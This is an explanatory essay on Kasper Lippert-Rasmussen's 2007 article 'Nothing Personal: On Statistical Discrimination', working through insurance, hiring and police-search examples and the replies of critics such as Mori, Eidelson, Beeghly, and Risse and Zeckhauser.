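# Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's "Nothing Personal: On Statistical Discrimination" (2007)

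## The article and its central claim

In "Nothing Personal: On Statistical Discrimination", the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether it is wrong to treat people differently based on statistics about the groups they belong to. He argues that relying on group statistics does not by itself make such treatment wrong, and that when the treatment is wrong, it is wrong for some other reason. The article appeared in *The Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2007 (volume 15, issue 4, pages 385 to 403), when Lippert-Rasmussen was at the University of Copenhagen.

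Statistical discrimination is an ordinary practice. The political philosopher Annabelle Lever (2016) gives examples in *Statistical Discrimination*: an employer who turns down women young enough to have children, expecting them to go on maternity leave; an insurer who charges young drivers more than experienced ones; and police who stop and search mainly young black men because of crime figures. Many people object strongly to the employer and the police, but hardly anyone objects to the insurer. Yet all three use a fact about a group to decide how to treat one of its members. So unless the insurer is doing something worse than most people suppose, the problem with the other two must be something other than their use of statistics, which is Lippert-Rasmussen's view.

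### Statistical and taste-based discrimination

Statistical discrimination means treating people differently because a trait they have is correlated, across a group, with something the decision-maker cares about. For example, a car insurer cannot know which customers will crash next year, but it knows their ages, and age predicts crashes to some extent. The insurer can therefore use age as a proxy, an easily observed trait that stands in for one that is harder to observe.

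Suppose that 10 in every 100 young drivers make an insurance claim each year, compared with 4 in every 100 experienced drivers, and that the average claim costs €5,000. A young driver then costs the insurer an average of €500 a year and an experienced driver €200, and the insurer sets its premiums to match. The young drivers' premium equals their group's average cost, but differs from what nearly every driver in the group actually costs. Ninety of the hundred cost the insurer nothing that year, but still pay €300 more than experienced drivers.

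A proxy can be useful even if it is wrong about ninety people in a hundred, as the legal philosopher Yuichiro Mori (2019) explains in *統計的差別と個人の尊重* ("Statistical discrimination and respect for the individual"). What it predicts only has to be more common among people who have the trait than among people who lack it. Ten in a hundred against four in a hundred is enough, but equal rates would make age useless as a proxy, even at ninety in a hundred. Mori calls statistical discrimination "spurious" when the supposed correlation hardly exists. His example is the old laws that denied women the vote on the assumption that they more often lacked the intelligence for politics. He thinks such laws were obviously wrong, but discrimination based on a real correlation is harder to judge.

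Taste-based discrimination is treating people worse out of dislike or prejudice towards their group. An insurer who disliked young people would charge them the extra €300 even if they crashed no more often than anyone else, and would lose their custom to competitors. The economist Gary Becker built his 1957 theory of labour-market discrimination on this kind of motive. In Becker's theory, as Nørregaard summarises it in *Accurate, Efficient, and Immoral?* (2025), employers sacrifice profit to avoid dealing with a group they dislike. Economists argued that competition ought to put such employers at a disadvantage and gradually drive the practice out.

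Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) offered a different explanation, in which an employer who knows too little about individual applicants relies on what is known, or believed, about their group. The philosopher Vanessa Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, credits these two papers with starting the discussion of statistical discrimination. In the models that followed, the worse-rated group kept getting lower wage offers because this kind of discrimination can be profitable.

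The two kinds can mix, as when an employer dislikes a group and also has accurate figures that count against it. Nørregaard calls this biased statistical discrimination. The title "Nothing Personal" fits the purely statistical case, in which the decision-maker has nothing against the people concerned and would treat them like everyone else if the numbers were different. This case is also the proper test of the thesis, because when hostility is present it is hard to tell whether one is objecting to the hostility or to the use of statistics.

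### Why the word is neutral

In everyday speech, people who call something discrimination are usually condemning it. Lippert-Rasmussen does not use the word that way, and a reader who does will find his thesis close to self-contradictory.

Lippert-Rasmussen distinguished three senses of "discrimination" in *Private Discrimination*, published the year before "Nothing Personal". In the broadest sense, people discriminate whenever they differentiate between others in a way that harms some of them or shows a preference, which nobody can avoid doing. In the condemning sense, to discriminate is to act impermissibly, which would make it senseless to ask whether all discrimination is unjust, a question scholars do ask. He therefore wants a sense in between. Roughly, someone discriminates against Y by treating Y differently from Z, to Y's disadvantage, because Y and Z belong, or seem to belong, to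 different "socially salient" groups. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it shapes how people deal with one another across many areas of life, as with groups based on sex, race or religion, but not people with green eyes.

In *Diskrimination*, a Danish article from the same year as "Nothing Personal", Lippert-Rasmussen (2007) gives further reasons for keeping wrongness out of the definition of discrimination. If "discrimination" meant wrongful differential treatment, it would be circular to say that an act is wrong *because* it is discriminatory. The moralised definition also misdescribes some disagreements. People who argue over whether hospitals should give elderly patients lower priority for scarce treatment can agree that this is discrimination but disagree about whether it is unjust.

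In the same Danish article, Lippert-Rasmussen still grants that when something is discrimination, that is a good indication that it is wrong, though it isn't necessarily wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry quotes almost the same claim from his 2014 book, that being discrimination is "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness".

Economists and most philosophers use "statistical discrimination" to cover the use of any predictive trait, whether or not it is socially salient. Lippert-Rasmussen's 2006 definition is narrower. Under it, insurers who use genetic information against people with unlucky genes are not discriminating, because those people do not form a socially salient group, at least at present. He is still willing to call the practice unjust. The difference in definitions matters little for the 2007 thesis, but it shows how sharply he separates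 whether a practice is discrimination from whether it is wrong.

### Three ways of being wrong

Lippert-Rasmussen distinguishes two questions that "Why is discrimination wrong?" can express. The first is whether any of the features that make something discrimination also make it wrong. Answering it requires setting aside features that usually accompany discrimination but need not. The second is what makes familiar cases of discrimination wrong, as he thinks most of them are. The answer to that question may be any feature of those cases, including features that not all discrimination has.

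Discrimination typically makes opportunities less equal, and that is a good reason to object to it. But imagine an immigrant group whose members put so much into their children's schooling that the children end up with better prospects than everyone else. Discriminating against this group would make opportunities *more* equal. So unequal opportunity may well explain what is wrong in most actual cases of discrimination, but it cannot be what makes discrimination wrong in itself.

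Lippert-Rasmussen runs a similar test on social salience in his 2006 paper. He compares racial discrimination (against Danish citizens of Arab descent, for example) with an eccentric's discrimination against anybody who has an ancestor from Inverness, other things being equal. The first usually involves hatred, harm and supremacist ideas, which the second lacks, but he thinks this difference is contingent. If the Inverness case involved the same hatred and harm, it would be hard to see why the group's salience should make a moral difference of its own.

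Philosophers also call an act pro tanto wrong when it is wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh that wrong. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing overall, but still owes the friend an apology. Finding a case where statistical discrimination is acceptable on balance therefore does not establish the thesis, because it does not show that the discrimination is free of wrong. A critic can accept the case and still say that the discrimination was wrong in one respect.

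Lippert-Rasmussen addressed this reply in 2006 when discussing a stock example from the legal literature, in which prison officers briefly separate inmates by race during a race riot. He says that this isn't wrong. He also denies the weaker claim that it is always better to sort prisoners by their individual characters, partly because officers may judge individuals less accurately than they judge groups.

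That leaves practices that are wrong because of some further feature. A clear example is Lever's discussion of the employer who avoids women of childbearing age. She writes that, from a feminist point of view, the objection is that women can be legally penalised for their fertility, although they generally get pregnant as a result of sex with men. The objection, on her account, is not that the employer generalises, or that he overlooks women who cannot have children or do not want them. It would therefore stand even if he knew exactly which applicants would have children.

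### What the thesis says

This account of the article's main claims relies on page references in Scholes and Mori and on a note by Lippert-Rasmussen himself. The most general claim is that statistical discrimination is not intrinsically objectionable, which Scholes attributes to this article and Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 paper together. She cites page 403, the last of the article, for the claim that failing to treat people as individuals does not automatically indicate a moral problem. She cites page 386, near the start, for the more practical claim that there may be a case for statistical discrimination in some contexts, such as trying to hire the best qualified people efficiently. Mori cites pages 394 and 395 when he lists writers who doubt that respect for individuals can explain what is wrong with discrimination.

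In his Danish article, Lippert-Rasmussen considers the view that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, where disrespect means treating someone as though they had a lower moral status than they do. He replies that structural discrimination in favour of men need not involve disrespect of that kind, and adds in a note that something similar is true of statistical discrimination, citing "Nothing Personal". For example, an insurer can regard a nineteen-year-old as the moral equal of a fifty-year-old and still charge the nineteen-year-old more.

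These claims are cautious. As "not automatically" and "may be a case" indicate, Lippert-Rasmussen rejects only the inference from "they judged her by her group" to "they wronged her". An example of vicious statistical discrimination does not refute the claims, since he does not deny that such cases exist. Nor can anyone use the claims to clear a particular employer or police force.

The claims are still contestable, as the case of a young driver shows. Suppose a careful nineteen-year-old who will never have an accident pays €300 a year more for insurance than an experienced driver, because other people her age crash. Someone who thinks the practice is pro tanto wrong will say that she has a complaint, but that the benefits of a working insurance market outweigh it. To keep his thesis, Lippert-Rasmussen has to say either that she has no complaint or that it is about something other than the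 statistics. Lever's treatment of the case supports the second answer. She argues that private insurance could not exist if companies were unable to protect themselves against bad risks, so there seems nothing inherently objectionable in charging inexperienced drivers more. But she adds that the gap must not make it all but impossible for most young people to drive, since they would then never gain the experience that might lower their premiums. On this reading, the complaint is about the size and effects of the burden. That seems the more natural account, because most of the grievance would disappear if the surcharge were only €20, even though the insurer would be generalising exactly as before. This isn't conclusive, since the generalising could still be a minor wrong.

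The thesis leaves open which further features make a practice wrong and whether the statistics used are accurate. Lippert-Rasmussen's own answer to the first question, in his work of this period, is mainly the harm done to people who are already badly off. Lever emphasises the second question more than he does. She argues that statistics are difficult to construct and require care, and that many people cannot interpret even simple ones. She also asks why a statistical generalisation should now be able to justify inequalities that people once defended by appeal to religion or common sense.

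### The article among his other writings

"Nothing Personal" followed two papers on discrimination that Lippert-Rasmussen published in 2006, "The Badness of Discrimination" in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* and "Private Discrimination: A Prioritarian, Desert-Accommodating Account" in the *San Diego Law Review*. "Private Discrimination" sets out the general view that discrimination is bad because of its consequences, which matter more when they fall on people who are worse off. Statistical discrimination was an obvious next subject because, as Scholes observes, many of the best-known theories locate the wrong of discrimination in offensive attitudes or beliefs about a group, and an unprejudiced insurer who relies on group statistics has neither.

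In his 2011 paper "We Are All Different" (*The Journal of Ethics*), Lippert-Rasmussen returned to one part of the argument and asked whether statistical discrimination violates a right to individual treatment. Mori and others criticise his definition of treating someone as an individual, which comes from that paper and not from the 2007 article.

Oxford University Press published Lippert-Rasmussen's book *Born Free and Equal? A Philosophical Inquiry into the Nature of Discrimination* in 2014 (some bibliographies say 2013). It is much broader than the article. It analyses the concept of discrimination and, according to Holroyd's *Implicit Bias and Analyses of Discrimination* (2015), also covers proportional representation, racial profiling and "reaction qualifications", the advantages a job candidate has only because of how other people respond to them. Lever's *Racial Profiling and the Political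 Philosophy of Race* groups the 2007 article with this book and a piece from 2006, as part of a literature that treats profiling as one example among many of a general problem about judging individuals by probabilities.

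## An employer who screens applicants by group averages

Hiring and training staff costs money, so employers often want people who will stay. Suppose an employer has 100 jobs to fill and 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Past records show that 70% of people from group A stay for five years, compared with 80% from group B. She knows nothing else about the applicants. If she hires only from group B, she can expect 80 of the 100 to stay. If she hires 50 from each group, she can expect 75.

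Screening by group therefore gets her five more employees who stay. It also excludes all 700 people in group A who would have stayed. Most would-be stayers in group B miss out too, since there are only 100 jobs, but each B applicant has a one-in-ten chance of being hired, while A applicants have none.

### Adding a reference

Now suppose she can ask former employers for references. 90% of the people who would stay get a good reference, as do 20% of those who would leave. In group A, 630 stayers and 60 leavers have good references, so an A applicant with a good reference is 91% likely to stay (630 out of 690). For a B applicant the figure is 95% (720 out of 760). Group membership still helps predict who will stay, but the gap between the groups has shrunk from ten percentage points to between three and four.

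| How the employer fills the 100 jobs | Expected stayers |
|---|---|
| Half from each group, no references | 75 |
| Group B only, no references | 80 |
| Good references only, ignoring group | 93 |
| Good references, group B only | 95 |

References help her much more than group membership does, and once she has them, also screening by group adds fewer than two stayers. But references take time to collect, while group membership is often easy to see, which is mainly why proxies are appealing.

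Real employers may not combine the two kinds of evidence correctly. In a hiring experiment, Campos-Mercade and Mengel (2022) attributed about 40% of the hiring gap to "Bayesian" statistical discrimination, in which employers weigh group and individual evidence as probability theory prescribes. They attributed another 40% to statistical discrimination that departed from this standard, and left 20% unexplained or possibly taste-based. One source of the excess discrimination was conservatism, which means giving new evidence too little weight, and it mattered most when the evidence was very informative. In the example, an employer who reads the good references but still thinks in terms of 70% and 80% sees a gap about three times its true size, even though her group statistics are accurate.

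One group can also lose out when the averages are the same. Scholes describes an employer who accepts graduates of universities she knows to be good and rejects graduates of those she knows to be weak. She also rejects everyone from foreign universities she has never heard of, simply to avoid the uncertainty.

### Accuracy and Schauer's pilots

People often object that generalisations about groups are inaccurate. They may mean that a generalisation is false, which makes the discrimination spurious in Mori's sense, and hardly anyone defends spurious discrimination. Or they may mean that it is true but has exceptions. In the example, the employer believes nothing false about the 700 stayers she excludes. She thinks each has a 70% chance of staying, which is the right estimate given her evidence.

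Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, argues that inaccuracy cannot be the core problem with stereotyping, by which she means judging a person by real or apparent group membership. A claim such as "women are empathetic" allows for exceptions, and it may be true both of women in general and of the particular woman being judged. That woman could still complain that nobody had looked at her as an individual, and her complaint, if sound, must rest on something other than error.

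The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that the complaint is impossible to satisfy. His main example, as Mori reports it, is a rule that airline pilots must retire at 60. Sight, hearing and reactions tend to decline with age, so age serves as a proxy for them. A 60-year-old with excellent eyesight may think the airline should test each pilot instead. Schauer replies that tests also rely on generalisations. A pass mark rests on an assumption about how well pilots with sound faculties usually score, and a fit pilot may fail on a bad day and an unfit one may pass.

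Schauer adds that a world without generalisations would be undesirable even if it were possible. Licensing exams for doctors keep out some people who would have practised well, but nobody wants the fully individual alternative, which is to let everyone practise and ban only those who go on to make serious mistakes. Individual assessment also gives assessors more discretion, and so more room for bias and arbitrary decisions.

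Mori answers that even if every assessment generalises, some do so less than others. A sight test assesses the individual pilot more directly than a date of birth does, so it may be preferable, other things being equal, even if its cost sometimes justifies the age rule. This seems right. Individual assessment can still have value even if, as Schauer's argument shows, it cannot be an absolute requirement. The reference in the hiring example is also only a statistical guide, but it's a much better one than group membership.

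Mori sees pages 394 and 395 of "Nothing Personal" as continuing Schauer's criticism, which equates respect for individuals with avoiding generalisations. But Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, list the article among works holding that people who fail to treat others as individuals wrong them in a distinctive way. Mori's reading fits better with the article's claim that such a failure is not automatically a moral problem. Scholes cites page 401 for an example in which someone relies on a general category, and ignores other relevant information, purely to benefit the person concerned. She would have preferred an example closer to commercial hiring, where the employer isn't acting out of goodwill towards the applicant.

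The article makes an exception for some accurate statistics. According to Scholes, who cites pages 400 to 403, Lippert-Rasmussen worries about statistical discrimination that can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Scholes gives her own example of a company in West Africa whose British managers were encouraged to promote African staff but expected them to perform badly. The managers took responsibilities away from the posts they promoted people to, so those people had no chance to prove them wrong. The same could happen in the hiring example. If employers give people from group A the dullest jobs because they expect them to leave, more of them will leave, and the 70% figure will be accurate partly because employers acted on it.

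### Whether she deserves the job less

The political philosopher David Miller objected on different grounds in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). In his example, which Mori sets out, some applicants are women, statistics show how likely men and women are to take parental leave, and leave lowers the firm's results. An employer who hires purely on predicted behaviour must then rate every woman's expected productivity lower. Miller replies that a woman does not deserve the job any less because women take more leave on average. Nobody can say that a particular woman will be less productive because she will want children, he argues, and assuming so fails to respect her as an individual.

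Desert usually depends on what a person has done or is like, and the leave that other women take isn't part of this woman's record. But an employer is paying for future work, and an applicant's record matters largely as a guide to that work. In *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, Arneson (2006) describes the best-qualified applicant as the one whose hiring would most advance the firm's morally innocent goals. He says that even an applicant's own habit of absenteeism is only a statistical indicator of what the employer cares about. If he is right, Miller can't reject sex as a basis for hiring merely because it yields probabilities, since exam results also yield probabilities.

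Miller could reply that an applicant's past absences are at least her own. Scholes similarly distinguishes qualifications from group membership. She argues that an engineering degree directly indicates what an applicant can do, whereas a figure for a group has no necessary connection with the applicant. This distinction helps to explain why exam results seem a fairer basis than sex. It is less helpful for judging who will stay for five years, because nothing an applicant has already done shows directly that she will. All the evidence on that question is probabilistic, though some of it is more closely tied to her own conduct.

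Arneson also denies that the best-qualified applicant has a right to the job. He imagines the owner of a doughnut shop, one of several in the area, who announces that he will hire on a whim. The owner does not seem to wrong the better-qualified applicants he passes over. A manager who did the same might breach a duty, but to shareholders rather than to applicants. On this view, Miller's applicant could deserve the job without being wronged if she doesn't get it. This is easier to accept when one doughnut shop hires on a whim than when every employer in a town does.

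Parental leave is an awkward test of the desert objection, because much of the force of Miller's case may come from something other than desert. Mori mentions an employer who rejects an applicant because she has announced plans to take leave. This employer isn't relying on what other women do, but Mori thinks the rejection may still be wrong for some reason other than a lack of respect for individuals. Lever's objection to penalising women for their fertility could be that reason.

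### The 2011 definition and its police officers

In his 2011 paper, Lippert-Rasmussen defined treating someone as an individual in a way that allows generalising. X treats Y as an individual if and only if X's treatment of Y draws on "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available to X".

An employer fails this test if she hires from group B without asking for references she could easily get. She also fails it if she collects references but refuses to consider group membership, because equally good references still leave a gap of three to four points between the groups. The calculation shows that group figures remain relevant unless the applicant's own work history settles the question, whereas Scholes suggests that they lose their relevance once the employer knows that history.

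Lippert-Rasmussen uses two examples, which Mori describes in detail, to distinguish statistical discrimination from failing to treat people as individuals. In the first, a police officer decides whether to arrest white people solely by checking for a criminal record. He looks at all the relevant information about non-white people before deciding, because they commit crimes more often according to the example's statistics. He also weighs such information with a bias, so that a full review would be less likely to end in arrest for a white person. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this officer statistically discriminates against non-white people but treats them as individuals.

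The second officer is looking for whoever stole an expensive watch. She stops every passer-by to check whether they have it. She discriminates against nobody, but she ignores differences in dress and behaviour that bear on who the thief might be, so by the definition she fails to treat people as individuals. Since statistical discrimination and the failure to treat people as individuals can each occur without the other, Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that the ideal of individual treatment cannot show that statistical discrimination is wrong.

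Mori doubts the first example. Other evidence can clear a non-white person with a criminal record but not a white person with one, so the officer may be discriminating against white people and failing to treat them as individuals. He also argues that the conclusion does not follow even if both examples work. Ice can explain a car crash, although most cars cross ice safely and many crashes happen on dry roads. Likewise, a failure to treat people as individuals might explain why some statistical discrimination is wrong, even if other cases involve no such failure.

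Mori is right about the inference, but the 2007 thesis depends only on the more modest point that someone can rely on group statistics and still treat people as individuals. The employer who combines references with group membership is a less contrived example than the police officer. She uses all the information she has about every applicant, whether from group A or group B, so Mori's complaint about the white suspects doesn't apply to her.

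### Autonomy instead of information

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson raised another problem for the definition in his 2015 book *Discrimination and Disrespect*. Siblings tend to get similar grades. Suppose a university could look up the grades of an applicant's older sister but rejects him without doing so. By the 2011 definition, it has failed to treat him as an individual, which seems absurd. In a passage that Munch and Knudsen quote, Eidelson objects that the definition turns a worry about one way of mistreating people into "a much more general requirement of epistemic conscientiousness", or care in handling evidence.

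This would be a serious problem if Lippert-Rasmussen thought that every failure to treat people as individuals was wrong, but his general point is that some are not. He can accept that the university fails the test and still say it has done nothing wrong. But then his definition no longer matches what people mean when they complain about not being treated as individuals.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, ties the ideal to autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her own life through her choices. In his later formulation, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life. They must also not disparage her capacity to make her own choices when predicting what she will choose. A sister's grades do not reflect the applicant's choices, so the university can ignore them.

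Eidelson can also explain what goes wrong in Miller's case. Suppose an applicant has always put work first and has said publicly that she doesn't want children. An employer breaks the first condition by ignoring this and considering only her sex, and the second by assuming that maternal instinct will decide for her. But neither condition forbids generalisation as such, and inferring from a woman's past choices that she is unlikely to take leave is also a generalisation. Eidelson agrees with Lippert-Rasmussen on this, though he thinks the wrong lies in disrespect, where Lippert-Rasmussen would look for harm.

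Mori largely accepts the autonomy account but thinks it permits too much, because an employer who weighs a woman's choices properly may still count her sex against her as well. He therefore adds that using a socially salient trait that people cannot change requires an important purpose and the lack of a more neutral way to achieve it. If A and B were racial groups, the employer with references would have trouble meeting this condition, because considering group raises the number of stayers she can expect only from 93 to 95.

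More basically, Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy and individuality are the same thing. Wrongfully locking someone up violates her autonomy without obviously disregarding her individuality. Eidelson could say that only some violations of autonomy disregard individuality, but they reply that he would then have to explain which ones do.

### The bigot on the bus

In a 2018 paper, Beeghly tests both definitions on a case from the history of gay rights. In 1965, protesters picketed Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia that refused to serve people who looked queer. Beeghly imagines a man who rides past on a bus and silently thinks of the protesters as "degenerate pedophiles". He grew up in a closed sect that taught him this, and no better information is reasonably available to him, so he passes the 2011 test. He meets Eidelson's first condition for the same reason, and perhaps the second,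 if he believes that the protesters freely chose to act on their desires. Yet Beeghly thinks he clearly does something wrong.

She also argues that the 2011 definition cannot explain why individual treatment matters. On that definition, someone who misjudges a cup in their cupboard after ignoring easily available information fails to treat the cup as an individual, but does not wrong it. Some further value, such as respect for persons, has to explain why such treatment matters for people.

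These arguments defeat the view that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals. Neither Lippert-Rasmussen nor Eidelson holds that view, as Beeghly acknowledges. The bigot may be more of a problem for Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based account, because it is hard to say whom a silent thought on a bus has harmed. Beeghly answers that this way of thinking persists and still harms gay and transgender people, but that point is more about the attitude in general than about one man's thought.

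In *Erin Beeghly's "What's Wrong with Stereotyping?"*, a short piece about her book of that name, Beeghly (2025) says that judging people by group membership is not always wrong. When it is wrong, it tends to be wrong in several ways at once, and failing to treat people as individuals is never the only one. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, objects that this pluralism offers no way to settle disputes in which one person finds a stereotype disrespectful and another denies it, or thinks its benefits outweigh the disrespect. An employer and a rejected applicant could easily have the same dispute.

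### Smokers

Scholes asks whether statistical discrimination in hiring is troubling even when it is legal and involves no disadvantaged group. The employer in her example has twelve good candidates for five interview places. Two of them smoke, and the employer has read that smokers are less productive on average, so he drops both.

Scholes finds this somewhat degrading, because it treats applicants as "bundles of risks". Insurers do that too, but insurance could not work otherwise, and customers knowingly accept it in return for protection. Hiring does not depend on it, applicants may not know it is happening, and work is a much bigger part of most people's identity than insurance. It also puts pressure on applicants' private lives, since a smoker who sees the question on the form can give up smoking, lie, or probably lose the job by answering truthfully or refusing to answer.

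Scholes claims only that the practice warrants moral concern, and allows that a full assessment might justify it. Lippert-Rasmussen could agree with most of this, since lost jobs and pressure on private life are harms. The charge of degradation is harder to sustain in Scholes's own example, because the employer had already chosen the twelve applicants for their qualifications and experience, and used smoking only to shorten the list. The pressure to give up smoking would be just as strong if every smoker really were less productive. Scholes could answer that the pressure would then at least concern the applicant's own work, as the pressure to stay fit enough for a job does. When the employer relies on the group average, an unusually productive smoker has to give up a private habit or lose the job over a fault he doesn't have.

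## Police who search people by group

Suppose two groups, A and B, of 10,000 people each live in a city. In group A, 2% of people carry contraband, such as illegal weapons, compared with 1% in group B. The police have time for 1,000 stops and know nothing about anyone except their group.

| | Stops in A only | Stops split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers found | 20 | 15 |
| Innocent people stopped in A | 980 | 490 |
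| Innocent people stopped in B | 0 | 495 |

If police stop only people from A, they find five more carriers and stop five fewer innocent people overall. But the whole burden then falls on A, whose innocent members face a one-in-ten chance of being stopped instead of one in twenty, and police still find nothing in 98 of every 100 stops.

Real police figures may be unreliable. Officers who search only A will record carriers only in A, even if some people in B carry too. Risse and Zeckhauser's *Racial Profiling* (2004) mentions a newspaper report that police in Massachusetts were far more likely to search the cars of black and Hispanic drivers after a traffic stop, although searches of white drivers more often led to drug charges.

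It is harder to say what is wrong with profiling when the statistics behind it are accurate. Mogensen (2017), in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, borrows a definition from Lippert-Rasmussen's 2006 work. Profiling is "unalloyed" when unprejudiced police, relying on accurate statistics, reduce crime by using otherwise acceptable tactics to enforce justified laws. It can be unalloyed even in a racist society. Mogensen thinks that most opponents of racial profiling would object even to unalloyed profiling. He cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67% of Americans rejected any use of race to predict crime when officers choose which drivers to pull over.

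### Risse and Zeckhauser's conditional defence

Risse and Zeckhauser define racial profiling as police action that relies on race, ethnicity or national origin "and not merely on the behavior of an individual". They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes more often, and that searching those groups more reduces crime better than any other measure with the same cost and disruption. If either assumption is false, they see no case for profiling. They also condemn police abuse and searches of minorities beyond what is useful for fighting crime.

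Risse and Zeckhauser would reject searching only A even on grounds of efficiency, because people in B would get a "free crime". If six more people in B started carrying weapons because nobody searched them, they would outnumber the five extra carriers caught in A. Heavier searching might also deter people in A, which is a reason to search A more. Risse and Zeckhauser therefore favour searching every group, but at different rates.

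The American legal scholar Randall Kennedy argued that profiling does more harm than good once one counts the resentment, hurt and loss of trust it causes among minorities. Risse and Zeckhauser reply that most of this harm comes from underlying racism, for which profiling is a focal point, and that only the harm profiling adds should count against it. They think that if the United States abolished profiling and changed nothing else, black Americans would be only slightly better off.

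Risse and Zeckhauser call harm "expressive" when it occurs mainly because of harm attached to other practices or events. Expressive harm can still be large, as one of their own examples shows. A neo-Nazi march past the homes of Holocaust survivors hurts because of what the Nazis did, yet cancelling it would spare the survivors all the hurt it was going to cause. The claim that profiling adds little harm therefore has to rest on the imagined ban, and they admit that conclusive evidence either way is hard to find. They also think the argument might support searches for contraband in certain neighbourhoods, but probably not drug searches on the New Jersey Turnpike, which they doubt would reduce the drug trade enough.

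Risse and Zeckhauser then consider whether profiling is unfair to the people searched. Public goods often burden some people more than others, as when a country drafts only young men or an airport builds a runway near particular homes. They think a group's objection to carrying an extra burden for security is answered if the group gains on balance, or if the innocent people searched receive compensation. They argue that black Americans could gain from profiling, because most crimes by black Americans have black victims. Similarly, group A might gain if its carriers mostly threaten other people in A.

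Searches can benefit a group overall while making some of its members worse off. Between 1991 and 2000, state troopers stopped Elmo Randolph, a black dentist who drove a gold BMW to his office near Newark, more than fifty times. He said they never gave him a ticket. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that the stops probably did not benefit him, and say that only a much more urgent crime problem could justify such a burden on people in his position. They also concede that many black Americans have good reason to reject the argument that the searches serve their interests, given the history of the police who would carry them out. The argument also does not extend to Arabs whom security staff single out, since it is hard to see how they would benefit more than anyone else.

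### Lippert-Rasmussen's writing from 2006 and 2007

According to Mogensen, Lippert-Rasmussen's "Racial Profiling Versus Community" (2006) suggests that profiling black Americans may fail a test that the political philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed in 1992. Cohen asked whether an argument for a policy still justifies it when particular members of society make that argument to others. He imagined a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that these parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The premises may be true, but the kidnapper cannot use them to justify himself, because he makes the second one true.

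Members of B would be in a similar position if they defended the searches by citing A's higher rate of carrying weapons when their own unjust treatment of A had caused it. This objection accepts the statistics but depends on B's responsibility for the difference between the groups, so it would not apply if that difference had an innocent cause. In *Racial Profiling and Background Injustice*, Bou-Habib (2011) examines a "responsibility-based" account of this general kind as one explanation of why profiling seems worse when the group already suffers injustice.

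Mogensen cites "Nothing Personal" (2007) on the higher car insurance premiums that young men pay (p. 385) and the minimum age for driving (p. 395). Extended to police, the article's thesis implies that officers who search A more often do not wrong people in A merely by relying on the 2% figure. That is consistent with the 2006 suggestion, because B's responsibility for the figure would be a further fact about the case.

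### Weighing the harm

Lippert-Rasmussen explains what does make discrimination wrong in another 2006 paper, "Private Discrimination". The paper is about discrimination by employers, clubs and other private agents, but he says in a note that he sees no intrinsic moral difference between this and other discrimination. His account should therefore also cover the police.

Lippert-Rasmussen takes from Arneson a formula for judging a practice. The formula weights how much better or worse off the practice leaves each person than the alternative would. A loss matters more if the person's life is going badly overall, which is the prioritarian part, and less if the person deserves the loss. The right practice is the one with the best weighted total. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't fix the weights, which he thinks people can set only roughly and intuitively.

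Suppose, for simplicity, that each search of an innocent person does one unit of harm. Compared with an even split, searching only A adds 490 units of harm in A and removes 495 in B. If the groups are equally well off and equally deserving, these changes almost cancel out. The police also catch five more carriers. Leaving deterrence aside, the account therefore implies that searching only A is better.

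Suppose people in A are so much worse off that harm to them counts double. Searching only A then adds 980 units of harm and removes 495. To make up the difference, each of the five extra catches would have to do as much good as sparing 97 people in B a search. Taking a gun from someone about to use it might do that, but confiscating a little cannabis would not. If B is the disadvantaged group instead, the policy adds 490 units and removes 990, so the case for searching only A is stronger than when the groups were equal.

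Desert gives no reason to treat innocent people in A and B differently unless one group deserves more for some other reason. One such reason, which Lippert-Rasmussen mentions, is that someone who has as much as other people despite facing discrimination has probably had to work harder for it, and so probably deserves more. Desert also reduces the weight of what the carriers lose when the police catch them.

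Counting every search as one unit leaves out much of what Lippert-Rasmussen considers distinctive about discrimination. A single act may do almost no harm in an otherwise fair society, so he applies his principle to whole sets of acts. He thinks the harm of each further act rises steeply once a person has suffered enough of them. Stigma also spreads to members of the group who have never been searched. Risse and Zeckhauser suspect something close to the opposite, that profiling and other racism together do less harm than the sum of what each would do alone, so that removing one of them helps little. This disagreement is factual, and it matters a great deal for someone like Randolph.

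Lippert-Rasmussen also differs from Risse and Zeckhauser on what follows from background injustice. They use it to attribute less of the harm to profiling. On his account, it makes whatever harm profiling does cause count for more, because the people harmed are worse off. But this weighting can also favour the searches. If people in A are the main victims of the weapons, the benefits of finding the weapons go to them, and those benefits count double too.

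Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that there would be a duty to discriminate when nothing else would produce as much moral value. That duty would extend to the police, which some readers will find hard to accept. He adds that this view need not make anyone lenient about discrimination in actual circumstances, where he thinks it does not have such good results.

### Discrimination that harms nobody

Slavny and Parr (2015) argue in *Harmless Discrimination* that discrimination can be wrong even when it harms no one, which would mean that harm is not the only thing that makes it wrong. In their main example, Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, rejects applicants with dark skin because she dislikes being around them. She uses her connections to get each of them an extra place at Oxford, which they would not otherwise have had and which suits them just as well. She also hides what she is doing,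 so she doesn't encourage others to discriminate. In another example, a man votes against a job candidate because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. Nobody ends up worse off in either case, but Helen and the voter still seem to act wrongly.

Lippert-Rasmussen had suggested an answer in 2006, when discussing discrimination that turns out for the best. He wrote that one can criticise the discriminator's reasoning or character without saying that the act was wrong. Slavny and Parr reply that this answer depends on the view that intentions never in themselves make an act wrong, and they think that view has unacceptable results in other cases. For example, they say that a woman acts impermissibly if she robs a post office only because she enjoys crime, even if criminals will kill her family unless she robs it.

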